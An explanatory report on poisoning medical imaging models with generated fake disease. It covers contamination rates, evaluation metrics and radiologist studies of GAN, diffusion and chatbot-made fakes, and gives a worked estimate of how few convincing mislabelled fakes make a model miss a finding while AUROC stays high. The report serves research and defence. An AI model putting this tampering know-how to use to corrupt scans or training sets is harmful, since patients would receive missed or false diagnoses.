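# Poisoning medical imaging models with fake disease: how much contaminated training data does harm

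## What does it mean to poison a medical imaging model with fake disease?

Medical imaging models are programs that read X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and other pictures of the body to find or measure disease. A training algorithm derives a model's rules for recognising disease from example scans, each labelled with a diagnosis or an outline of the diseased area. If some of the examples are wrong, the rules can be wrong too. Data poisoning means corrupting a model through its training examples. This report considers poisoning with fake pathology, which is computer-generated signs of disease. These may be a lesion inserted into a real patient's scan or part of a scan made entirely by an image generator.

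Poisoning predates its use against medical imaging models. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. Fake scans are mostly used for legitimate purposes. The review *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* describes researchers supplementing or even replacing real training data with images generated to match a chosen label, such as pneumonia present or pneumonia absent. Fake scans in a training set therefore don't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong.

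### How a model learns from labelled scans

A pneumonia classifier takes a chest X-ray and returns an estimate of the probability that the patient has pneumonia. Suppose that during training it returns 0.3 for an X-ray that a radiologist has labelled "pneumonia". A loss function converts the gap between output and label into a penalty. One common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, here about 1.20. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty. Next time the same X-ray might score 0.4, for a penalty of 0.92, and X-rays that resemble it will tend to score higher too. The algorithm repeats this over the whole collection many times, until the average penalty stops falling.

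Training includes no check that the label is right or that the patient exists, so a generated X-ray labelled "pneumonia" shifts the model's parameters just as a real one would.

A segmentation model has the finer task of deciding whether each pixel belongs to the lesion. In *Synthetic Poisoning Attacks*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used MRI scans from 150 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. Each scan came with a mask, an image of the same size that marks which pixels are tumour. They trained a U-Net, a neural network widely used for this task, to produce such masks. The training loss measures how far the predicted mask departs from the supplied one, so a single scan teaches the model about thousands of pixels at once. A fake can also mislead the model in more ways, because its mask can miss the fake tumour, sit in the wrong place or have the wrong edge, while a diagnosis on an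 X-ray can only be right or wrong.

### A formal definition

Let D be a set of n real labelled scans and P a set of m fakes. A developer who trains on both obtains the parameters

θ* = the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P; θ),

where L is the loss. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, express the attacker's problem as choosing P so that

L(V; θ*) is as large as possible,

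where V is a set of clean scans kept out of training. The two lines belong together. The developer does an honest job of minimising the loss on the contaminated set, and the attacker picks the contamination so that the result of that honest job does badly on ordinary patients. A poisoned model has not malfunctioned in any technical sense; it has fitted its data, and the data were false.

Finding the worst possible P is hard because testing each candidate requires training a model, and Cinà and colleagues describe the computation as very demanding for large networks. But contamination can do harm without being the worst possible P, and without an attacker. A weaker definition is more useful for fake disease: contamination is poisonous if a model trained on the contaminated set does worse than one trained on D when both are tested on the same clean patients. Li and colleagues in effect apply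 this test. Under this definition, fakes may turn out to do no damage. *Assessment of Using Synthetic Data in Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that scans from a generative adversarial network (GAN), one of the two main kinds of image generator, will not hurt a tumour model and may improve it.

### Tampering with the scan instead of the training set

Someone who wants a wrong diagnosis can also alter one patient's scan just before a trained model analyzes it, without changing the training data. Researchers call this evasion, and the altered scan an adversarial example. *Research on the robustness of the open-world test-time training model* (Pi, Wang and Pi, 2025) gives formulas for both evasion and poisoning. In evasion, the parameters θ stay fixed and the attacker searches for a slightly changed image that raises the loss. In poisoning, the attacker changes the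 training set, and θ changes as a result. Poisoning can therefore cause wrong readings wherever the model is used, rather than only on one altered scan.

Much of the literature that people cite on poisoning is about evasion, which alters the images given to a model after it has been trained. *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* (2019) reports that perturbing the images given to a trained U-Net reduced tumour overlap scores by up to 65%. *Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models* (2024) studies the same kind of tampering but calls it "poisoning inference data". Li and colleagues do change the training set in their experiment, but they support a remark about perturbed training data with a 2013 paper by Szegedy, which is known for introducing adversarial examples. Results from evasion experiments don't show how much fake disease a training set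 can contain before it harms the model.

The distinction between poisoning training data and tampering with inputs is less clear for models that keep updating themselves from the scans they read in use, because a tampered input is also a training example. Pi and colleagues attack a model of this type.

### Whom the errors fall on

Untargeted poisoning lowers a model's performance on ordinary patients. A poisoned pneumonia classifier misses more pneumonias of every kind and raises more false alarms. NIST classes this as an availability attack, because a bad enough model is unusable, and notes that standard performance metrics usually reveal it. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues were unsure that it posed much practical danger to deep neural networks. Attacks that kept the labels looking correct worked on such networks only if the attacker altered a large fraction of the training set.

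Targeted poisoning is the more worrying kind for medicine because it confines the errors to chosen patients or findings. A poisoned model might read nearly every chest X-ray correctly but miss small nodules near the collarbone. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) calls such attacks "insidious" because overall performance barely suffers. The target can be a single scan or a whole subpopulation. In the subpopulation attacks that NIST reviews, larger subpopulations require more poisoned samples, so a rare finding takes fewer samples to target than a common one.

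A backdoor makes a model err when an image contains a particular mark, called the trigger. NIST credits the first such attack to BadNets, a 2017 study in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class they chose. The network learned to associate the patch with that class, and then assigned the class to any image containing the patch. An attacker must tamper with data during training to implant the backdoor, and again when the model is in use to trigger it. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which covers healthcare imaging, notes that ordinary accuracy checks have difficulty finding backdoors because the model behaves normally on scans without the trigger. The trigger need not look like disease, so some caution is needed in applying backdoor results to fake lesions.

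### Intent and labels

Definitions differ on whether poisoning has to be deliberate. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, restrict the word to the deliberate injection of malicious samples. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* allows for poison that someone crafts "actively or passively", and *Generative AI in Medical Practice* treats both unintended errors and insider tampering as threats to the integrity of health data. Li and colleagues had no adversary in their experiment. They mixed GAN output into the training set to simulate developers adding synthetic scans without quality control, and called the result poisoned.

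The same images with the same labels produce the same model, whether someone added them by accident or to cause harm. But motive affects which images they add. A careless developer adds whatever the generator produces, while an attacker can use every fake image to target one finding. An experiment on accidental contamination is therefore a poor guide to what a deliberate attack could do at the same contamination rate.

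Labels matter at least as much, because they determine what the model learns from a fake. A generated X-ray that shows pneumonia and is labelled "pneumonia" has a correct label, even though the patient never existed. If a tumour is painted into a real scan and the scan is labelled "healthy", the label is wrong. In segmentation, the label is a mask, which is correct if it outlines the fake tumour and wrong if it leaves the tumour out or draws it elsewhere.

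The security literature draws a similar but not identical distinction between clean-label and dirty-label attacks. Cinà and colleagues' notation defines an attack as clean-label if each altered image keeps its original label. By that definition, painting a tumour into a healthy scan without changing the label is a clean-label attack, although the label is now false. Cinà and colleagues avoid this problem by adding that clean-label changes should be imperceptible and preserve what the image shows. In practice, attackers have not always managed this. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) reran several attacks presented as clean-label and found easily visible distortions, including a cat that was no longer recognisable as one. It is safer to check whether the label matches what the finished image shows.

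### Counting the fakes

The contamination rate is the share of fakes among all training images:

contamination rate = m / (n + m).

A training set of 900 real scans and 100 fakes is 10% fake. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) opens with a hypothetical insider who plants 250 poisoned images in a training set of one million, or 0.025%.

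The same contamination rate can describe different training sets. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 real X-rays and wants to study a rate of 20%. It can add 250 fakes, for a total of 1,250 images, or replace 200 of the real X-rays with fakes, which leaves 800 real ones. If performance drops after replacement, the cause could be the fakes, the loss of real images, or both. Both designs appear in the literature. Cinà and colleagues describe the poisoned set as the clean set plus extra samples, while *FedNIA* (2025), a defence for models that several institutions train together, defines one form of poisoning as altering a given fraction of a fixed-size dataset.

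The distinction between adding fakes and replacing real scans is easy to lose at high rates, because adding requires many more fakes. Reaching a rate r by adding to n real scans takes m = rn/(1 − r) fakes, so 1,000 real scans need 1,000 fakes for a rate of 50% and 5,000 for 83.33%. Li and colleagues tested rates up to 83.33%, and their algorithm describes the training set as the real scans together with the synthetic ones. But they had only 150 of each, so using all of them gives a rate of 50%. The higher rates imply that some real scans were left out. At 83.33%, at most 30 real scans can have remained, and a network trained on 30 real scans would probably do worse than one trained on 150, even without any fakes. Separating the effect of adding fakes from that of losing real scans would require another model, trained only on the remaining real scans.

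Even a carefully stated rate is an incomplete description and should be reported with the count m. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that an attack's success can depend strongly on dataset size even when the poisoned percentage stays constant, and they consider the percentage a poor basis for comparing studies.

### Measuring the damage

For segmentation the usual measure is the Dice coefficient, which compares the predicted lesion with the true one:

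Dice = 2 × (pixels in both) / (pixels in the prediction + pixels in the true lesion).

The overlap score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model finds, where a case is a pixel in segmentation and a patient or image in classification. A classifier that flags 45 of 50 pneumonia patients has a sensitivity of 0.90. Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels, both tumour and background, that the model labels correctly.

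In a brain scan of 10,000 pixels, a tumour might cover 100 pixels, or 1% of the image. In the middle row of the table, the model outlines 80 pixels, of which 60 are tumour, so its Dice score is 2 × 60 / (80 + 100). It misses 40 tumour pixels and wrongly includes 20 healthy ones, for a total of 60 errors.

| What the model outlines | Dice | Sensitivity | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
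| 80 pixels, 60 of them tumour | 0.67 | 0.60 | 99.4% |
| The tumour exactly | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If a tumour covers 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image, a model that misses it altogether still scores 99% for pixel accuracy, because it labels the 9,900 background pixels correctly. Müller, Soto-Rey and Kramer (2022), in *Towards a guideline for evaluation metrics in medical image segmentation*, point out that background often makes up more than 90% of a medical image, and they recommend Dice as the main metric. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, guidance for radiologists, discourage using accuracy for segmentation for the same reason. In Li and colleagues' results, Dice fell from 0.894 for the uncontaminated model to 0.747 for the most contaminated one, while pixel accuracy fell only from 99.83% to 99.67%.

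The Dice coefficient can also hide small missed lesions. If a scan contains one tumour of 1,000 pixels and another of 20, a model that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the small one scores 0.99. The review *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis* warns of this problem and favours counting lesions as well as pixels.

Classifiers need a different summary because they return scores, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as disease. The AUROC doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two pneumonia X-rays score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a diseased image with a healthy one, and the diseased image scores higher in all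 but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The AUROC changes very little under targeted poisoning because it is an average over patients. For example, a test set might include 1,000 pneumonia patients, 10 of whom have the presentation that an attacker has chosen. If the poisoned model scores those 10 below every healthy person and scores everyone else as before, the attack success rate (the share of targeted images on which the model makes the intended error) is 100%, but the AUROC falls by at most 0.01.

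## How convincing are fake lesions and fake scans?

The danger from fake pathology depends partly on how real it looks, because a developer who recognises a fake scan can delete it before training. Since 2018, researchers have tested how convincing the fakes are by showing doctors a mix of real and fake scans. Some tests measured whether doctors saw disease in the fakes, and others measured whether they realised the scans were fake. The results can differ a lot, because a doctor can diagnose a tumour without wondering where the image came from.

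### How generators make fake disease

A GAN consists of two neural networks trained together. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given image is fake. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones, and the generator to lower the discriminator's estimates. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the generator's penalty is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, if the discriminator puts a generated image's chance of being fake at 0.9, and about 0.7 if it puts the chance at 0.5. Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018) explain in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* that, in theory, enough training leaves the discriminator unable to tell real images from generated ones, so it returns 0.5 for every generated image.

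Researchers can put a lesion into a real scan by training a GAN to fill in a missing region. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) did this for lung cancer in *CT-GAN*. A CT scan of the lungs can contain over 157 million voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels), far more than GANs could then handle, so the team worked on small cubes cut from the scan. They blanked out the centre of each cube and trained the generator to fill it in from the surrounding tissue. The discriminator received the blanked cube together with either the original or the filled version, and classified the pair as real or fake.

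The generator's training examples determine what it puts in the gap. Mirsky and colleagues trained one generator only on cubes containing large nodules, the round masses that can indicate lung cancer, so it fills any gap with a large nodule. They trained another on cubes with nothing bigger than tiny benign nodules. When the gap covers a real cancer, this second generator replaces it with harmless-looking tissue. The altered cube then goes back into the patient's scan, which is otherwise unchanged.

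Other GANs redraw the whole image. The CycleGAN that Becker and colleagues used learns to convert healthy images into diseased ones, and the reverse, from a set of each. It doesn't need before-and-after pictures of the same patient.

A diffusion model can produce an entire radiograph from a written description. During training, a program mixes random noise into a real image:

noisy image = √a × real image + √(1 − a) × noise,

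where a ranges from nearly 1 (almost clean) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and a text such as "large pleural effusion on the left", meaning fluid around the left lung. Its loss measures how far its estimate of the noise is from the noise that the program added. To generate a new radiograph, the software starts with pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, with the text guiding every estimate. RoentGen, an open-source model from Stanford, makes chest X-rays in this way. The patient in such an image is wholly invented, whereas CT-GAN invents only the lesion.

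### CT scans with added and removed cancers

Mirsky and colleagues gave three radiologists 70 tampered and 30 authentic CT scans. The radiologists read the first 80 scans, 60 of them tampered, without knowing that any had been altered. They spent about ten minutes on each scan. According to the paper, they diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with injected nodules and called 94% of the patients with removed cancers healthy. They also judged that a third of the injected cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. They read the untouched scans accurately, raising no false alarms and missing one cancer patient in 30 readings.

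The removal figure may be slightly too high. In the paper's own table of diagnoses, the radiologists missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%) of patients whose cancers the software had removed. The table also differs from the text on a lung cancer screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017. According to the text, the model misdiagnosed every tampered patient. In the table, it was wrong on all 30 injections but still flagged cancer in 4 of the 30 removal cases.

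For the last 20 scans, ten of them tampered with, Mirsky and colleagues told the radiologists about the attack. The paper's introduction gives misdiagnosis rates of 60% for injections and 87% for removals, and *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, repeats those numbers. The paper's results section gives 70% and 90%. The higher figures probably include the screening model as a fourth reader that was always wrong. Three radiologists reading five injected scans make 15 readings, of which 60% is 9. Adding the model's five errors gives 14 of 20, or 70%. Likewise, 13 of 15 for removals (87%) becomes 18 of 20 (90%).

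The warning helped the radiologists detect added cancers but hardly helped them detect removed ones, though 15 readings of each kind are too few for a precise estimate. They also began to mistrust real scans. Their accuracy was 61% at detecting added cancers and 39% at detecting removed ones, and they had little confidence in their answers.

Crude fakes were much less convincing. Mirsky and colleagues pasted real nodules from other patients into ten healthy scans, and one of the three radiologists identified all ten as fake but also mislabeled three authentic scans as fake. The pasted nodules cut across airways, and their noise texture didn't match their surroundings. That radiologist was looking for fakes, so the fair comparison is with the 60% rate at which the GAN's injections fooled warned readers, not the 99% rate in the blind trial.

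### When the flaws are visible

Radiologists could sometimes detect images altered by early GANs. Becker and colleagues trained a GAN on 680 mammograms and showed original and altered images to three radiologists, who knew that a computer had modified some of them. At a resolution of 256 × 256 pixels, only one reader could tell altered mammograms from originals better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.66. At 512 × 408 pixels, the GAN left visible grid-like patterns, and all three readers identified the altered images reliably, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.97.

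Some of the readers' improvement in the second test may have come from knowing the results of the first and roughly which flaws to expect, rather than from the change in resolution. Still, real mammograms have about a hundred times the resolution that Becker and colleagues used, and the team concluded that the technology was not yet good enough to make an attack imminent.

In the higher-resolution test, readers could recognize a mammogram as fake and still get its diagnosis wrong. Their AUROC for telling cancer from healthy tissue, scored against the diagnosis of the original image, was 0.77 to 0.84 on unaltered mammograms and 0.59 to 0.69 on altered ones. The GAN left a grid pattern that revealed the alteration, but the altered images still contained false signs of cancer or lacked the real ones.

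Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Jekyll*, got more convincing results by training a GAN to add a disease to a whole image while keeping the patient's recognisable anatomy. They applied it to chest X-rays and to photographs of the retina, where diabetic damage can be scattered across the picture and filling in a single region would not be enough. Three hospital physicians then read 150 chest X-rays each, without knowing that any were fake. At least two of the three saw cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in 80% of the fakes meant to show it and in 88% of the real X-rays of patients who had it, a difference that was not statistically significant. When asked to sort real from fake, the physicians were right 50.3% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve.

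The study's design favored the fakes in two ways. The physicians were trainees in internal or general medicine who had experience with chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Mangaokar and colleagues also showed them only fakes that a separate disease classifier had scored above 0.8. A developer who adds a generator's unfiltered output to a training set will include many weaker images.

Diffusion models have replaced GANs in much of this work, and in at least one setting their images are much more convincing. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, clinicians recognised almost all of the CycleGAN images as AI-generated but took more than three quarters of the diffusion images for real photographs or altered versions of them.

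### Fakes from general-purpose AI models

Making a fake no longer requires training a generator. Tordjman and colleagues made fake X-rays with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a chatbot model that also produces images. The journal *Radiology* published their study in March 2026, and Neuroscience News reprints the abstract in *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. Seventeen radiologists from six countries read 264 X-rays in two sets. One set held 77 GPT-4o images and 77 real X-rays of various parts of the body, and the other held 55 chest X-rays generated by RoentGen and 55 real ones.

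At first the radiologists thought they were rating image quality and making diagnoses on the GPT-4o set. Asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) volunteered that some images were AI-generated. Some news coverage, such as MedBound Times' *AI-Generated X-Rays Fool Radiologists and Chatbots*, wrongly reports that radiologists correctly identified fake images 41% of the time. The figure is a share of readers and doesn't measure how many fakes each of them would have picked out. Many had no reason to be suspicious, because 76% did not know that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays, according to Blum (2026) in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*.

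Once they knew some images were fake, the radiologists sorted real from fake with 75% accuracy on the GPT-4o set and 70% on the RoentGen set, compared with 50% for guessing. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, reports individual scores of 58% to 92% on the GPT-4o images. Years of experience made no difference, though specialists in bones and joints did better than the others. The fakes tended to look too tidy, with very smooth bones, straight spines and symmetrical lungs.

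Tordjman and colleagues gave the same sorting task to four multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Hall (2026) reports in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* that accuracy on the GPT-4o set was 85.1% for GPT-4o itself, 82.5% for GPT-5, 59.1% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 56.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two most accurate models were the one that made the fakes and another from the same company. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5% on the RoentGen images, so part of its advantage on its own set may have come from having generated those images.

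Fake CT and MRI scans may be harder to recognise than fake X-rays. EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills* describes a July 2026 study in which Cronshaw and Williams adapted the diffusion model Stable Diffusion using only 20 to 30 reference images for each type of scan or body region. They put 20 fakes and 10 real images in an online survey of 182 radiologists, who recognised 75% of the fakes. The radiologists classified 91% of X-rays correctly, but only 77% of MRI and 70% of CT images. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that the difference between scan types was not statistically significant, and that only 24% of the radiologists recognised the most convincing fake, a head CT. With 30 images spread over several types of scan, one or two very good fakes could account for much of the difference.

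Detection rates were lower in a study of more recent generators. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. They gave each model the age, sex and findings from 320 real patients' records and asked for a matching diseased X-ray. In half the attempts, they also supplied a real X-ray of a healthy person of the same sex and similar age, so the model only had to add the disease. Four radiologists judged all 1,280 fakes and the 320 real diseased X-rays, one at a time.

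| Image model | What the model received | Fakes that readers detected | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2 | Text only | 48.7% | 118.2 |
| gpt-image-2 | Text and a healthy X-ray | 30.2% | 53.4 |
| gemini-3-pro-image-preview | Text only | 63.5% | 143.5 |
| gemini-3-pro-image-preview | Text and a healthy X-ray | 37.8% | 104.8 |

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones, and higher is worse. For comparison, Wang and colleagues split the real diseased X-rays into random halves and got an average FID of 43.4 between them. The best fakes came fairly close to that score. The measure deserves some scepticism here because it relies on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of images that includes no medical scans. Mangaokar and colleagues declined to use it for this reason.

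Across both models, fakes made from a real X-ray were detected 34.0% of the time, compared with 56.1% for those generated from text alone. A real X-ray supplies the ribs, noise and grey tones that a generator working from text has to invent, and fakes often get these details wrong. Real scans with a disease added are therefore the more worrying kind of fake for training data. Pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, was the easiest fake to catch, perhaps because it shows up as a fine line that the models drew badly.

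These rates do not apply directly to a hospital or a data archive. Fakes made up 80% of the images, and the readers knew to look for them, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work. Even so, they wrongly called only 7.6% of the real X-rays fake. When Wang and colleagues put the fakes that a reader had missed next to the matching patient's real X-ray, the reader picked out the fake about four times in five. Anyone checking a training set would rarely have such a pair to compare.

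### Fooling a reader and harming a model

None of these studies trained a diagnostic model on the fakes and measured the effect on its performance. The screening model that CT-GAN fooled was trained before it received any tampered scans, so its errors resulted from evasion rather than poisoning.

Realism also doesn't measure how much harm a fake does to a model. A fake that deceives every radiologist may be a good training example if its label is correct, and Cronshaw and Williams took the realism of their images as a sign that the images could be useful for training. An obvious fake can do damage if nobody looks at it, because the training algorithm doesn't reject images with grid patterns. The readers in Becker and colleagues' study easily recognised the altered mammograms, but the alterations still led them to the wrong diagnosis, and a model could learn the same false signs.

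A neural network may also respond to features that doctors overlook. Mangaokar and colleagues found that software trained on examples of their fakes detected them very well, although the physicians did no better than guessing. Two X-rays that look alike to a physician can therefore be quite different as training data.

A fake can also look authentic without showing the disease in its label. Wang and colleagues did not check whether their X-rays were diagnostically correct. In the *Jekyll* study, most of the physicians saw no enlarged heart in 10 of the 50 fakes that were supposed to have one. If those physicians were right, adding the 10 images to a training set as "cardiomegaly" would add 10 false labels.

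## How does a fake lesion teach a model something false?

A model tends to learn any rule that fits its training labels, and contamination does harm when that rule fails on real patients. Fakes can teach false rules in four ways. They can look like real disease but have the wrong label. They can have a disease label but show something with no diagnostic meaning. They can contain traces of the image generator, which the model then relies on instead of signs of the disease. And they can change how common each disease is in the training set. A single batch of fakes can do several of these at once.

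### Conflicting labels on similar images

Suppose a training set contains real CT scans with lung nodules, labelled "nodule", and fake scans with equally convincing nodules, labelled "healthy". Each real scan raises the model's nodule score for this appearance, and each fake lowers it. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, it has to give them the same score, which ends up somewhere between the two labels.

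The loss function determines the compromise. Let q be the share of nodule-like images that carry the false label "healthy", and let p be the model's score for "nodule". Under the logarithmic loss, the average penalty over these images is

−(1 − q) ln p − q ln(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − q)/p = q/(1 − p), so the penalty is lowest at p = 1 − q. If a fifth of the nodule-like images carry the false label, the model learns to score such nodules at 0.8, and a clinic that flags every scan that scores above 0.5 still catches them. False labels can therefore accumulate with little visible effect until q passes one half, when the score drops below 0.5 and the clinic misses all such nodules.

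*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) gives the same threshold for a whole dataset. With two classes and errors equally likely in both directions, the best decision rule doesn't change until half the labels are wrong. Fake disease can reach that threshold for one finding even when almost every other label in the dataset is right.

### The local contamination share

The share q has no standard name. "Local contamination share" is a convenient one, because it measures contamination only among images that look like a particular finding. A simple model relates it to the number of fakes. Suppose the training set has k real examples of the finding, all correctly labelled, and m fakes, all falsely labelled. The model can't tell a fraction r of the fakes from real examples. Those mr fakes join the k real images in one group of look-alikes. The model separates the remaining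 fakes from real disease, so they don't affect its score for real patients. The falsely labelled share of the look-alikes is

q = mr / (k + mr).

Suppose someone adds 200 scans with fake nodules, all labelled "healthy", to 10,000 real scans. The contamination rate in every row of the table is then 200/10,200, or about 2%.

| Real nodules (k) | Fraction of fakes that pass for real (r) | Local contamination share (q) | Learned score for a real nodule |
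|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 17% | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 17% | 0.83 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model starts to miss nodules when mr exceeds k. With 100 real nodules and perfect fakes, that takes just over 100 fakes, or about 1% of the training set. With 1,000 real nodules, it takes over 1,000 fakes, or about 9%.

The model is only illustrative, and real networks depart from each of its assumptions. Resemblance varies by degree, but the formula treats every fake as either a perfect match or irrelevant. A large network can also memorise individual images, so it does not have to give all look-alikes the same score. Training can also change r, which the formula treats as fixed. False labels reward the network for finding whatever separates the fakes from real scans, so r may fall as training goes on.

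Whether the model misses nodules also depends on the threshold. A screening programme that flags every scan scoring above 0.2 would start missing them only once q passed 0.8, which takes more than four convincing fakes for every real example. A nodule that scores 0.33 still ranks above healthy scans that score close to zero, so the AUROC, which depends only on ranking, could stay high while a clinic with a fixed threshold missed every nodule.

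### Evidence from mislabelled real images

Experiments on real images with false labels correspond to r = 1, since no generator traces distinguish the mislabelled images. They suggest that where the errors fall matters as much as how many there are. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports that networks tolerate an almost arbitrary amount of random mislabelling if they also have enough correct labels. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) explains why. If errors are spread evenly over ten classes, the correct label remains the most common one for each kind of image until 90% of labels are wrong, but only until 50% are wrong if all the errors in a class go to one other class.

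When Oyen and colleagues concentrated the labeling errors on clear-cut examples, far from the boundary between classes, accuracy dropped substantially with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong. That experiment used artificial data with two measurements per example, so its percentages don't apply to scans.

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, ran a similar comparison on microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. They chose the wrong labels at random in one version, and in the other favoured wrong labels to which a separately trained model gave a high probability, so the errors fell between classes that look alike. With 20% of labels wrong, the best accuracy was nearly the same, at 94.4% for random errors and 93.3% for errors between similar classes. With 50% wrong, it was still 93.8% for random errors but fell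 to 76.6% for errors between similar classes. The formula predicts roughly this pattern, because errors that mostly go to one similar class bring the local share close to the tipping point.

Those figures are the highest accuracies reached during training. By the last few rounds, accuracy at 50% noise had fallen to 52.3% for random errors and 56.5% for errors between similar classes, as the networks memorised the wrong labels. Long training can reduce accuracy in a way the formula doesn't account for.

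A chest X-ray experiment comes closer to targeted poisoning. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) changed "pneumonia" labels to "no finding" for one group of patients at a time and varied the share of that group's pneumonias that they relabelled. Patients under 20 made up about 6% of the training images, so relabelling all of their pneumonias changed fewer than 6% of the labels. As the relabelled share rose from 0 to 75%, the model missed a significantly larger share of young patients with pneumonia, but neither its overall performance nor its AUROC for young patients changed significantly. The AUROC for young patients fell below that of the whole test set only somewhere between 75% and 100%. This fits the prediction that false labels push scores below a threshold well before they disrupt the ranking.

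The damage also spread to similar patients. When Kulkarni and colleagues targeted patients aged 60 to 80, the model missed more pneumonias in those aged 40 to 60 as well. An attacker may be unable to confine the errors to one group, because the attacker does not control which images the network treats as alike.

### A false pattern labelled as disease

A generator prompted for a nodule might produce a smudge instead, and a model trained on these images learns to link smudges to nodules. Whether this causes false alarms depends on how many healthy patients in the training set have the same kind of smudge, because their correct labels lower the score. If there are h such patients, the model learns a score of mr/(h + mr). With 200 convincing fakes, the score is 0.09 if 2,000 healthy scans show the smudge and 0.80 if only 50 do.

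If no real patient has the pattern, the false rule has no effect in the clinic unless someone deliberately adds the pattern to a scan, as in a backdoor attack. The grid marks left by early GANs are probably harmless for this reason. The most dangerous patterns are benign variants that occur in patients but are too rare in the training data to correct the error.

The same thing can happen at the level of pixels in segmentation. A mask that extends beyond the edge of a fake tumour labels healthy tissue as tumour, and nearly every real patient with a tumour has similar healthy tissue next to it.

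A software error in a study of liver disease provides an example. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) used 460 MRI examinations from three scanners, A, B1 and B2. In 115 of them, the software that cut out the liver missed it and recorded most of the measurements as zero. On scanners A and B1, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, so a classifier trained on those scanners could learn that these zeros meant cirrhosis. That would be false on B2, where none of the 22 affected patients had it.

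The classifier's AUROC for cirrhosis on B2 was 0.171, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The blank images can account for almost all of this. B2 had about 35 patients without cirrhosis, and 22 of their images were blank. If the classifier ranked those 22 above every cirrhosis patient and guessed on the other 13, its AUROC would be 0.5 × 13/35, or about 0.19. After Pritha and colleagues corrected the error, the measured AUROC rose to 0.519. The false rule did so much harm because so many real patients on B2 showed the pattern.

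Ordinary medical images contain similar false signs. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites models that relied on surgeons' skin markings in photographs of moles and on chest drains in X-rays.

### A shortcut through the generator's traces

Even with correct labels, fakes can mislead a model if they differ consistently from real scans. Suppose most images labelled "pneumonia" are generated and most labelled "healthy" are real. Any trace of the generator then predicts the label, and the model may learn the trace first if it is simpler than the signs of disease. Such a trace is called a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. A real scan of a patient with pneumonia lacks the trace, so the model tends to label it healthy.

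Such traces are easy for a network to find. In *CTForensics*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on CT slices from one generator and tested it on that generator and nine others. It averaged 96% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from differences unrelated to the generators, since all the real slices came from a single collection and the fakes came from ten other sources. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) notes that detectors for everyday photographs often rely on differences in compression and resolution. A compression mark can serve as a shortcut for a diagnostic model in training just as well as a trace left by a generator.

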